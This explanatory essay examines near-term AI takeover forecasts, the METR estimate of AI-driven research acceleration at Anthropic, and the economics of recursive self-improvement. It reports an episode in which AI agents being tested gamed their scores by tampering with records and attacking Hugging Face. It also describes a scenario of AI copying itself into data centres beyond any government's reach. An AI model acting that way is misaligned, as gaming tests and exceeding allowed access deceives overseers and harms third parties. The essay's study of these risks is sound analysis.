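# Could slower progress or a higher capability bar prevent a near-term AI takeover?

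## What would have to go differently for the near-term danger to pass?

In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems able to overthrow a government could exist within about a year if nothing slows their development. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made modern chatbots possible. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave the warning as a private citizen. He made his case in three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He repeated it a few days later in an interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at roughly one in three.

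Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models AI development, had just shifted their forecasts in the same direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI would probably be able to do AI research without human researchers at some point in 2027. The evidence that influenced them most was a study of the developer Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

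Christiano's odds hold "if we do not slow", and Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Both forecasts also rely heavily on judgement. Christiano told his Toronto audience that nobody has a quantitative model that could estimate the probability of a takeover, and that any figure is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". So the near-term danger, meaning roughly up to the end of 2028, could pass if AI progress slows, if taking power requires more ability than these forecasters expect, or if some event interferes first.

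### What counts as a takeover

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain power over human institutions and humans can no longer take that power back. By Christiano's standard, anyone who wanted to stop the systems, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. It would be a takeover if AI systems ran a country's army and data centres and nobody could switch them off, but not if rogue AI agents shut down a hospital network for a week before people restored it.

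An AI takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly after it, but he counts the loss of human self-determination as a disaster even if everyone lives. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely outcome is that everybody on the planet dies. People often blur takeover and extinction. When Eli Lifland wrote that humanity might "no longer be in control" of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others for something much milder. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange in his newsletter, thezvi.

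People could also use AI to seize power. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes this from AI takeover, in which the AI systems themselves seize power. Tom Davidson, who studies power grabs by people, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that military coups have been common when people could get away with them, and that a tiny number of people might come to control an extremely powerful technology. If a general ordered an obedient AI army to dissolve parliament, the AI would be doing what it was told. Better methods for making AI obey would therefore reduce the risk of AI takeover but would not prevent a coup like this, and might even make one easier.

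### The milestones on the way

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the computer security skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI wanted to measure skill, but the agents cheated to get a good score by tampering with records and attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Christiano regards the episode as similar in form to a takeover attempt, but without the ambition to take over.

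The capability bar is the level of ability at which AI systems become takeover-capable, meaning they could take over by their own efforts, given the defences of the time. The bar depends on those defences, so no fixed test score marks it. A system good enough at hacking to disable today's power grids might fall short once the operators have hardened them. Reaching the bar also doesn't imply that a system would try to take over. Christiano's forecast to reporters in October likewise left open whether AI systems would fight humans. He saw a real chance that within six to 18 months systems would exist such that, if they fought openly against humans, "it would be very hard for humanity to prevail", as quoted in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

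Forecasters mostly date other milestones that are easier to define. Lifland and colleagues use the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human team in the world. An SAR might be hopeless at diplomacy or running a factory. The Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is much broader. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it would match the best tax lawyer on tax law and the best cardiologist on a difficult diagnosis. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It would outclass the lawyer and the cardiologist as thoroughly as chess programs now outclass grandmasters.

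None of these milestones is the same as the capability bar for takeover. An AI could in principle be capable of taking over through hacking and persuasion alone, even if it were a mediocre mathematician, and a TED-AI could fall short of the bar if its opponents had good defences and plenty of AI of their own.

An SAR could lead to takeover through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. For example, an automated researcher might find a cheaper way to train its successor, and the successor might then need half the time to find the next saving. Mowshowitz expects this loop to carry a developer quickly from an SAR to a TED-AI or to superintelligence.

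The point of no return is the time after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz distinguishes it from the time when AI systems are visibly in charge and the time when people die. AI systems might copy themselves into data centres in a dozen countries, where no government could stop them, while ministries continue to open as usual for months. A calm 2028 would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

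### The chain of conditions

Bales outlines the usual argument for expecting AI systems to take power. In this argument, AI systems become more capable than humans in many domains, more numerous, and embedded in armies and economies. Some of them pursue goals, and because money, technology and influence help with almost any goal, these systems tend to seek them. Developers do not yet know how to ensure that the goals include respect for human flourishing. But Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some of these steps and partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

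For a forecast with a date on it, the argument comes down to four conditions. Let T be the date.

- **N**: no outside event stops the process before T.
- **B**: some AI system reaches the capability bar by T.
- **A**: an AI system at the bar is misaligned and attempts a takeover by T.
- **S**: the attempt succeeds by T.

A takeover of this kind needs all four, so its probability is a product:

P(takeover by T) = P(N) × P(B | N) × P(A | N, B) × P(S | N, B, A)

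P(B | N) is the probability that AI reaches the bar, given that no outside event has stopped the process. The vertical line means "given".

The numbers in this example are invented. If T is the end of 2028 and P(N) = 0.9, P(B | N) = 0.4, P(A | N, B) = 0.5 and P(S | N, B, A) = 0.8, the product of the four probabilities is 0.144, or about 14%.

Each probability in this formula should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions have been met, because multiplying enough cautious, separate guesses makes almost anything look unlikely. The probability of an attempt, A, therefore applies to a world where developers have rushed to reach the bar by 2028. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align even an SAR, and Mowshowitz suspects that AI systems that build their own successors would become more misaligned with each cycle. Confidence that researchers will solve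 alignment by 2045 is not a reason to expect a solution by 2028. The probability of success, S, should also be fairly high almost by definition, because an AI at the bar is one that could win. Success is still not certain, because the AI could blunder or meet a defence it did not foresee.

### Where each possibility acts

A slowdown and a higher bar both affect B. Takeover-capable AI arrives when AI ability, which rises over the years, reaches the capability bar. Slower progress delays that date, and so does a higher bar, because ability has further to climb. Bales gives one reason to take a higher bar seriously. He concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting AI that strong is still speculative.

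A slowdown in AI progress would show up in measurements of AI ability. But if a takeover requires more capability than expected, AI could keep improving on schedule and still be unable to take over.

The measurements might also be misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. If he is right, today's systems are further below the bar than the charts suggest, and they would cross it later even if progress hasn't slowed and the bar hasn't moved. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could reliably complete in real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts projected, which would count as slower progress.

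An intervening event would lower P(N). If P(N) in the invented example fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the 14% would fall to 8%. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who co-founded the firm Gladstone AI, described such an event in Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. In their scenario, a rogue AI incident leaves 93 million people without power for a month, two million of them die, and Trump then meets Xi Jinping to negotiate a halt. This breaks the chain, but only after a different kind of catastrophe. Even then the halt might not hold because, according to Jeremie Harris, the United States lacks the technology to verify that China has stopped.

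The danger could also pass for reasons unrelated to speed or ability. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz considers a far more capable AI that repeats the Hugging Face episode. It might get its reward and stop seeking further control, or decline to escalate because of the risks, which would lower A. People might also notice in time to reverse the damage, which would lower S.

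### Unplanned or chosen, prevented or postponed

An unplanned slowdown could happen if, for example, good research ideas became harder to find or chips ran short. Christiano grants that the current pace cannot last indefinitely, but he said in his second lecture that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown within the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In a chosen slowdown, developers or governments would limit the speed of frontier development. Christiano argues that companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

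Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes these among the ways the forecast could fail: governments could stop the companies, the companies could stop themselves, the estimates could be wrong, or research could run into a bottleneck. Only the last two would count against the forecasters, because Lifland and colleagues set deliberate slowdowns aside from the start. A pause in 2027 would leave their forecast untested, while a year of disappointing research with no pause would show that they had misjudged something.

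A shortage of good ideas slows every developer who faces it, without a treaty or inspectors, but nobody controls when it ends, and there is no guarantee that anyone will have prepared. A pause, by contrast, binds only those who take part. Christiano particularly fears that a company will build a dangerous system, hold it back for safety reasons, and then lose it to thieves who will use it.

Neither kind of slowdown prevents a takeover by itself. The table extends the invented example to the end of 2032. It keeps P(N) at 0.9 and P(S | N, B, A) at 0.8 throughout. This is a simplification, because a longer period gives more time for something to intervene.

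| Invented case | P(B \| N) | P(A \| N, B) | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, to end of 2028 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Slower progress or higher bar, to end of 2028 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Fast progress, to end of 2032 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Slower progress or higher bar, to end of 2032 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 25% |
| The same, with the extra time spent on alignment | 0.7 | 0.2 | 10% |

The delay halves the risk by the end of 2028. Four years later most of that benefit is gone, because AI has reached the bar in most of the cases where it was late. The last row differs because people used the time to make AI systems less likely to attempt a takeover. Stronger defences would also help, by raising the bar as AI becomes more capable. A delay alone could prevent a takeover permanently only if AI never reached the bar, and a few years of slow progress would not show that it never will.

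## What is the forecast of takeover within a year or two based on?

The arrival date of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) depends on the pace of progress, meaning how fast AI capability improves as a multiple of its historical rate. The forecasters' main evidence about that pace is METR's study of a single company, Anthropic.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, headcounts, and figures on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. METR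 took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, the models gain nearly as much in one year as they used to gain in two.

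After weighing this against its interviews and the internal data, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a passage Mowshowitz reprinted in thezvi, they wrote that they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the benchmark result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

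The forecast also depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical document for a released model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7x, and that METR said its own figure was higher because it included the newer models. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the trend. The internal models make a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-off jump.

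METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but much less sure how much AI had contributed. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

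For now, AI mostly assists human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study.

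Outsiders can check only part of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything non-public, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

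Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, since METR saw all the evidence and still settled on about 2x. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. The public is being asked to trust the judgement of a small team that did not fully agree.

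### How 2x became 1.7x

METR's estimate of 2x covers every cause of faster progress. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the speedup caused by AI was 1.7x. They isolated AI's contribution because that is the part that could lead to further speedups.

The number is easy to check roughly. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of that increase is 0.72, so the AI-driven pace is 1.72. If the causes multiply rather than add, and the pace is 2, the result is 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74. Other combinations give results from 1.67 to 1.8, so the second digit doesn't mean much. The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters far more. With the same 80% share, the AI-driven pace would be only 1.24x if the true acceleration were 1.3x, and 2.6x if it were 3x.

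The low end of METR's estimate would not be much of a surprise, because Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to thezvi. So the shift in the forecasts depends on METR's central estimate being about right.

A 1.7x pace of progress differs from a 1.7x labour uplift, which would mean that AI makes research staff 1.7 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues stress that the faster pace is much more significant. Staff time is only one input to progress. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute each year, and more productive staff still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

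An example with invented numbers shows the size of the difference. Suppose half of a company's progress comes from larger training runs and half from better methods, and that methods improve with the square root of staff productivity because experiments queue for chips. If AI makes the staff 1.7 times as productive, methods improve about 1.3 times as fast, and the overall pace rises only to

0.5 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.15.

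For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, methods would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. That would require the staff to be 2.4² times as productive, or nearly six times. If METR is right, AI is already making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

The AI Futures Project's own model had not predicted this. Its forecasters had published results less than three months earlier, each using his own settings. Even Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. The forecasters have considered whether wrong parameters or flaws in the model's structure explain the miss, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and have reached no strong conclusions. Part of the reason may be that outsiders in August could not see the unreleased models that strengthened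 METR's result.

A surprise that large might also count against the measurement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a study like METR's would report 1.7x or more 80% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if it were false. Starting from a 4% chance, the report would raise the probability to

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25.

That calculation gives the old model more weight than its makers now do, and they had other evidence of faster progress. Still, they could have concluded that METR's estimate was probably too high, but they mostly concluded that their model had predicted progress that was too slow.

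The AI Futures Project estimates that the new figure, a 1.7x AI-driven pace in November 2026, is five months ahead of its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*. That scenario describes how automated research might lead to superintelligence, and many readers thought it too fast.

### From the pace of progress to a date

Lifland and colleagues then estimated when the SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | What it projects forward | Date of the SAR |
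|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported gains in productivity, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The extra research productivity that comes with each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
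| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulated histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. An AI with poor taste could write flawless code for uninformative experiments. This method extends the recent rate of progress until AI has the taste that an SAR needs, which gives a date of July or September depending on how the method treats uncertainty in the settings. It assumes no further speed-up from automation, so the early date comes entirely from the pace that Anthropic has supposedly already reached.

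The labour uplift method gives the latest date. It takes the productivity gain that staff report in their own work and assumes that it keeps growing by the same factor each month. The authors think the date could be wrong in either direction. Staff may exaggerate, which would make the date too early, but an exponential curve may be too cautious because it leaves out how automated research speeds up further research.

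The automation method relies on a chart in which Anthropic sorts its research tasks by how much of the work AI does. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolated from the same data that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Fitting a straight line to shares of tasks can mislead, though, because AI presumably takes over the easier tasks first, and the last 10% could take longer to automate than the previous 40%.

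The ECI method starts from the observation that AI's contribution to research seems to have grown faster than the index, so each new point must bring a larger productivity gain than earlier points did. The method assumes that this gain per point keeps rising at a steady rate. If staff reports of earlier productivity gains are accurate, the SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI was barely helping 12 months ago, the whole gain is recent, so the trend is steeper and the date moves up to July.

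Davidson's model applies only if there is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made improvements in algorithms accelerate progress without a matching growth in chips. In the model, AI then reaches superintelligence in about a year, so the SAR has to come before that. Whether such an explosion would happen is disputed.

The forecast comes from the AI Futures Model, which simulates how automation feeds back into research. It uses the model's existing settings and only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. Fewer than one in 25 histories meet that condition even under Kokotajlo's settings, and the February 2027 date describes what tends to happen next in them. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is in slight tension with METR's finding that AI could not yet make important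 contributions alone, although an AI could have decent taste and still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised. Also requiring a 1.2x speedup from AI in May 2026 moved the forecast later, because the speedup grows more slowly in the remaining histories than in the average history that meets the November condition.

The agreement among these methods is less impressive than the table suggests. The research taste method and the filtered model both depend on the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The labour uplift and automation methods use reports from people who build or use AI systems, as does the ECI method's later date. If Anthropic turned out to be unusual, or its staff had misjudged their gains, most of these dates would move together.

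Lifland and colleagues' overall forecast was a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only even odds of an SAR before 2029. All these dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### Has progress really accelerated?

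METR's comparison uses Anthropic's past as the baseline. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. It also warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some of the acceleration could therefore be Anthropic catching up with the rest of the industry. For example, if Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year while the rest of the industry gained 13, a gain of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old rate but only about 1.5 times the industry's.

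Epoch AI had found signs of faster progress across the industry before METR's study. Its April paper, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted different curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An improvement in method like that can speed up progress without AI having done any of the research, and there is no guarantee of another one next year.

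The spring releases did not settle whether AI progress had sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at the length of tasks AI could complete. At a 50% success rate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the existing trend but well within the margin of error, and at 80% it was on the trend or slightly below. Claude Mythos looked like a bigger jump. Todd estimated from its other scores that it should manage tasks of about six hours at 80% reliability, which would be six months of progress in two months. METR's autumn data, which came from later models, weakened the case for a one-off jump, but most of the evidence on what caused the change is redacted.

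Self-reports are the weakest part of the case. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent said Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold, according to The Decoder, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff using the best internal model put their gain at about twelvefold in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

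There are good reasons to doubt such numbers. In a trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal 4x would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Its author thought that very unlikely.

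Output data don't rely on self-assessment, but they can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa used several economic models to estimate what the increase implied for research. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every model put the uplift for researchers from coding agents alone above 2x (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed, and AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be.

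METR's 2x estimate comes mainly from how fast the models improved, so accepting it doesn't require believing the 12x figure. A large gain in individual productivity would also produce a smaller gain in the overall pace. With the invented shares used above, even a true 12x would give an overall pace of only about 2.2x. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but a wide range of other poll results would have been too.

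Anthropic was more cautious than METR in public. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had also become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further gains, according to Benzinga (2026). A month later, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz.

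METR, which had read a private version of the Risk Report, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2x. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2x overall was plausible, according to Brinsa. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

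The dispute matters because Anthropic has a threshold that is supposed to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed that threshold. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to measure. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. So the gap between the two organisations is fairly small. A 1.8x speed-up would be below Anthropic's 2x threshold but still far beyond what most forecasters had expected.

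Faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to messier work, and this is the harder objection for the forecasters. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and Infobae reports METR's own warning that it could exaggerate the real improvement. Naam's evidence from real work at OpenAI and Google also suggests this gap. Naam and METR could both be right, because they looked at different companies and different kinds of task. But a company would not hand its laboratory over to an SAR that could only do well-specified tasks, because someone has to decide what to try after an experiment fails for no obvious reason. Naam's evidence therefore weakens the forecast dates for an SAR more than it weakens METR's estimate of 2x.

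In his interview with Christiano, Patel raised slowing revenue growth as another reason for doubt. If AI were improving twice as fast, we might expect customers to spend accordingly. But revenue doesn't test this claim well, because customers cannot buy the unreleased models behind METR's result. A company could keep its best systems for its own research and make faster progress even as its sales growth slowed. That explanation would be less plausible if equally capable models went on sale and customers still found little more to do with them than with earlier ones.

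## Could AI-driven AI research slow down by itself?

The 2027 forecasts rely on the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement, and the faster pace that METR estimated at Anthropic may be an early stage of it. But research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If the difficulty grows faster than AI's research ability, progress will speed up for a while and then slow down, even if no one decides to slow it.

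### The feedback equation

Software efficiency, A, is the amount of AI ability a company gets from a given amount of compute. It doubles when the company can train and run an equally good model on half the chips. Most models of the loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

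R is the research input, the total effort that goes into finding better methods. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a company gains by adding researchers who work at the same time. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. For example, a company can remove duplicate text from its training data only once, and the next improvement will probably take more work.

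While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips each time A doubles. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Researchers usually state this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with a threshold of 1. At exactly 1, A grows at a constant rate.

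Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. In the two invented cases below, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months.

| | Accelerating loop (β = 0.5) | Fading loop (β = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Change in time per doubling | 7% shorter each time | 7% longer each time |
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months |
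| Eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 22 months | 42 months |

In the accelerating case, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the equation gives infinite efficiency after less than four years. Real software must have a ceiling, so the equation must stop holding before then. Even in the fading case, ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient in three and a half years.

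The equation also assumes that AI does the research more or less alone. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence describes three stages on the way there. AI reaches adequacy when it could make some progress with no humans at all, parity when losing the AI would hurt progress more than losing the humans, and supremacy when removing the humans would help. Its author thinks AI is close to adequacy at AI research, guesses that parity might follow a couple of years later, and expects supremacy within another year. Until roughly parity, the slowest human step can still limit the pace of research, whatever the value of r.

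### Is r above or below 1?

Researchers can estimate r from history. As long as A grows at a steady rate, R^λ must be growing exactly as fast as A^β, and it follows that

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use exactly those figures. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth that disagree widely. If research effort triples each year, a tenfold annual gain in efficiency, the highest figure on their list, gives an r of 2.1. A 2.5-fold gain, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues found for the main phase of training at the largest scale, gives 0.83.

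The most recent estimate is by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research institute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares it with published estimates.

| What the estimate measures | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running costs of language models, mainly (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
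| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The language-model estimate comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). It is the only estimate whose whole range lies above 1, and the closest to the systems in question. But all these estimates describe past human researchers, and credible ones fall on both sides of the threshold.

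Tadepalli adds a second condition. AI must get cheaper to run on the research tasks it can already do, which is what his estimate of r measures, and it must also take over new tasks fast enough. Otherwise the tasks left to humans would limit progress, but if AI took over new tasks without getting cheaper, the company would have to spread the same AI workforce across more work. He finds that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, with a central estimate of 3.45 against the same threshold of 1, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

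Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. This figure only reflects how widely the published inputs vary, so he warns against treating it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The model leaves out compute shortages for experiments or training, which would lower the figure.

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, were slightly more bullish in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson first argued that r could be anywhere from 1 to 4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated what would happen once a company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, holding compute fixed. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimated a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump.

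That jump matters as much as r. Davidson and Houlden guess that automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They assume a doubling time of three months for that period, so at the median the first doubling after automation would take about 11 days. Even if each doubling then took 7% longer than the last, as in the fading case above, the first ten would take a little more than five months.

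Acceleration may also end early when r starts above 1. The simulation assumes that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it reaches its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero as it does. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, r is below 1 after six doublings. Progress would still be extremely fast then. The authors give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

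Lifland and colleagues used Davidson's toy model to get one of their 2027 dates for the SAR. The model can't show whether the loop accelerates, because it assumes the answer.

All this suggests that an r somewhat below 1 would not be enough to end the near-term danger. The initial jump would also have to be small, or full automation would have to come later. A shortage of compute for experiments could keep the jump small.

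### When ideas have to wait for chips

AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and the experiments need chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, there would be a very long queue for those chips. How much this would slow research depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments.

Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of labour, human and AI. The research input is then

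R = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is below 1, neither input replaces the other well. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the product K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows the research input as labour grows, with K fixed at 1 and γ at 0.5.

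| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). As labour grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays fixed, so an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the research input. R then stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so the feedback loop fades for any β above zero.

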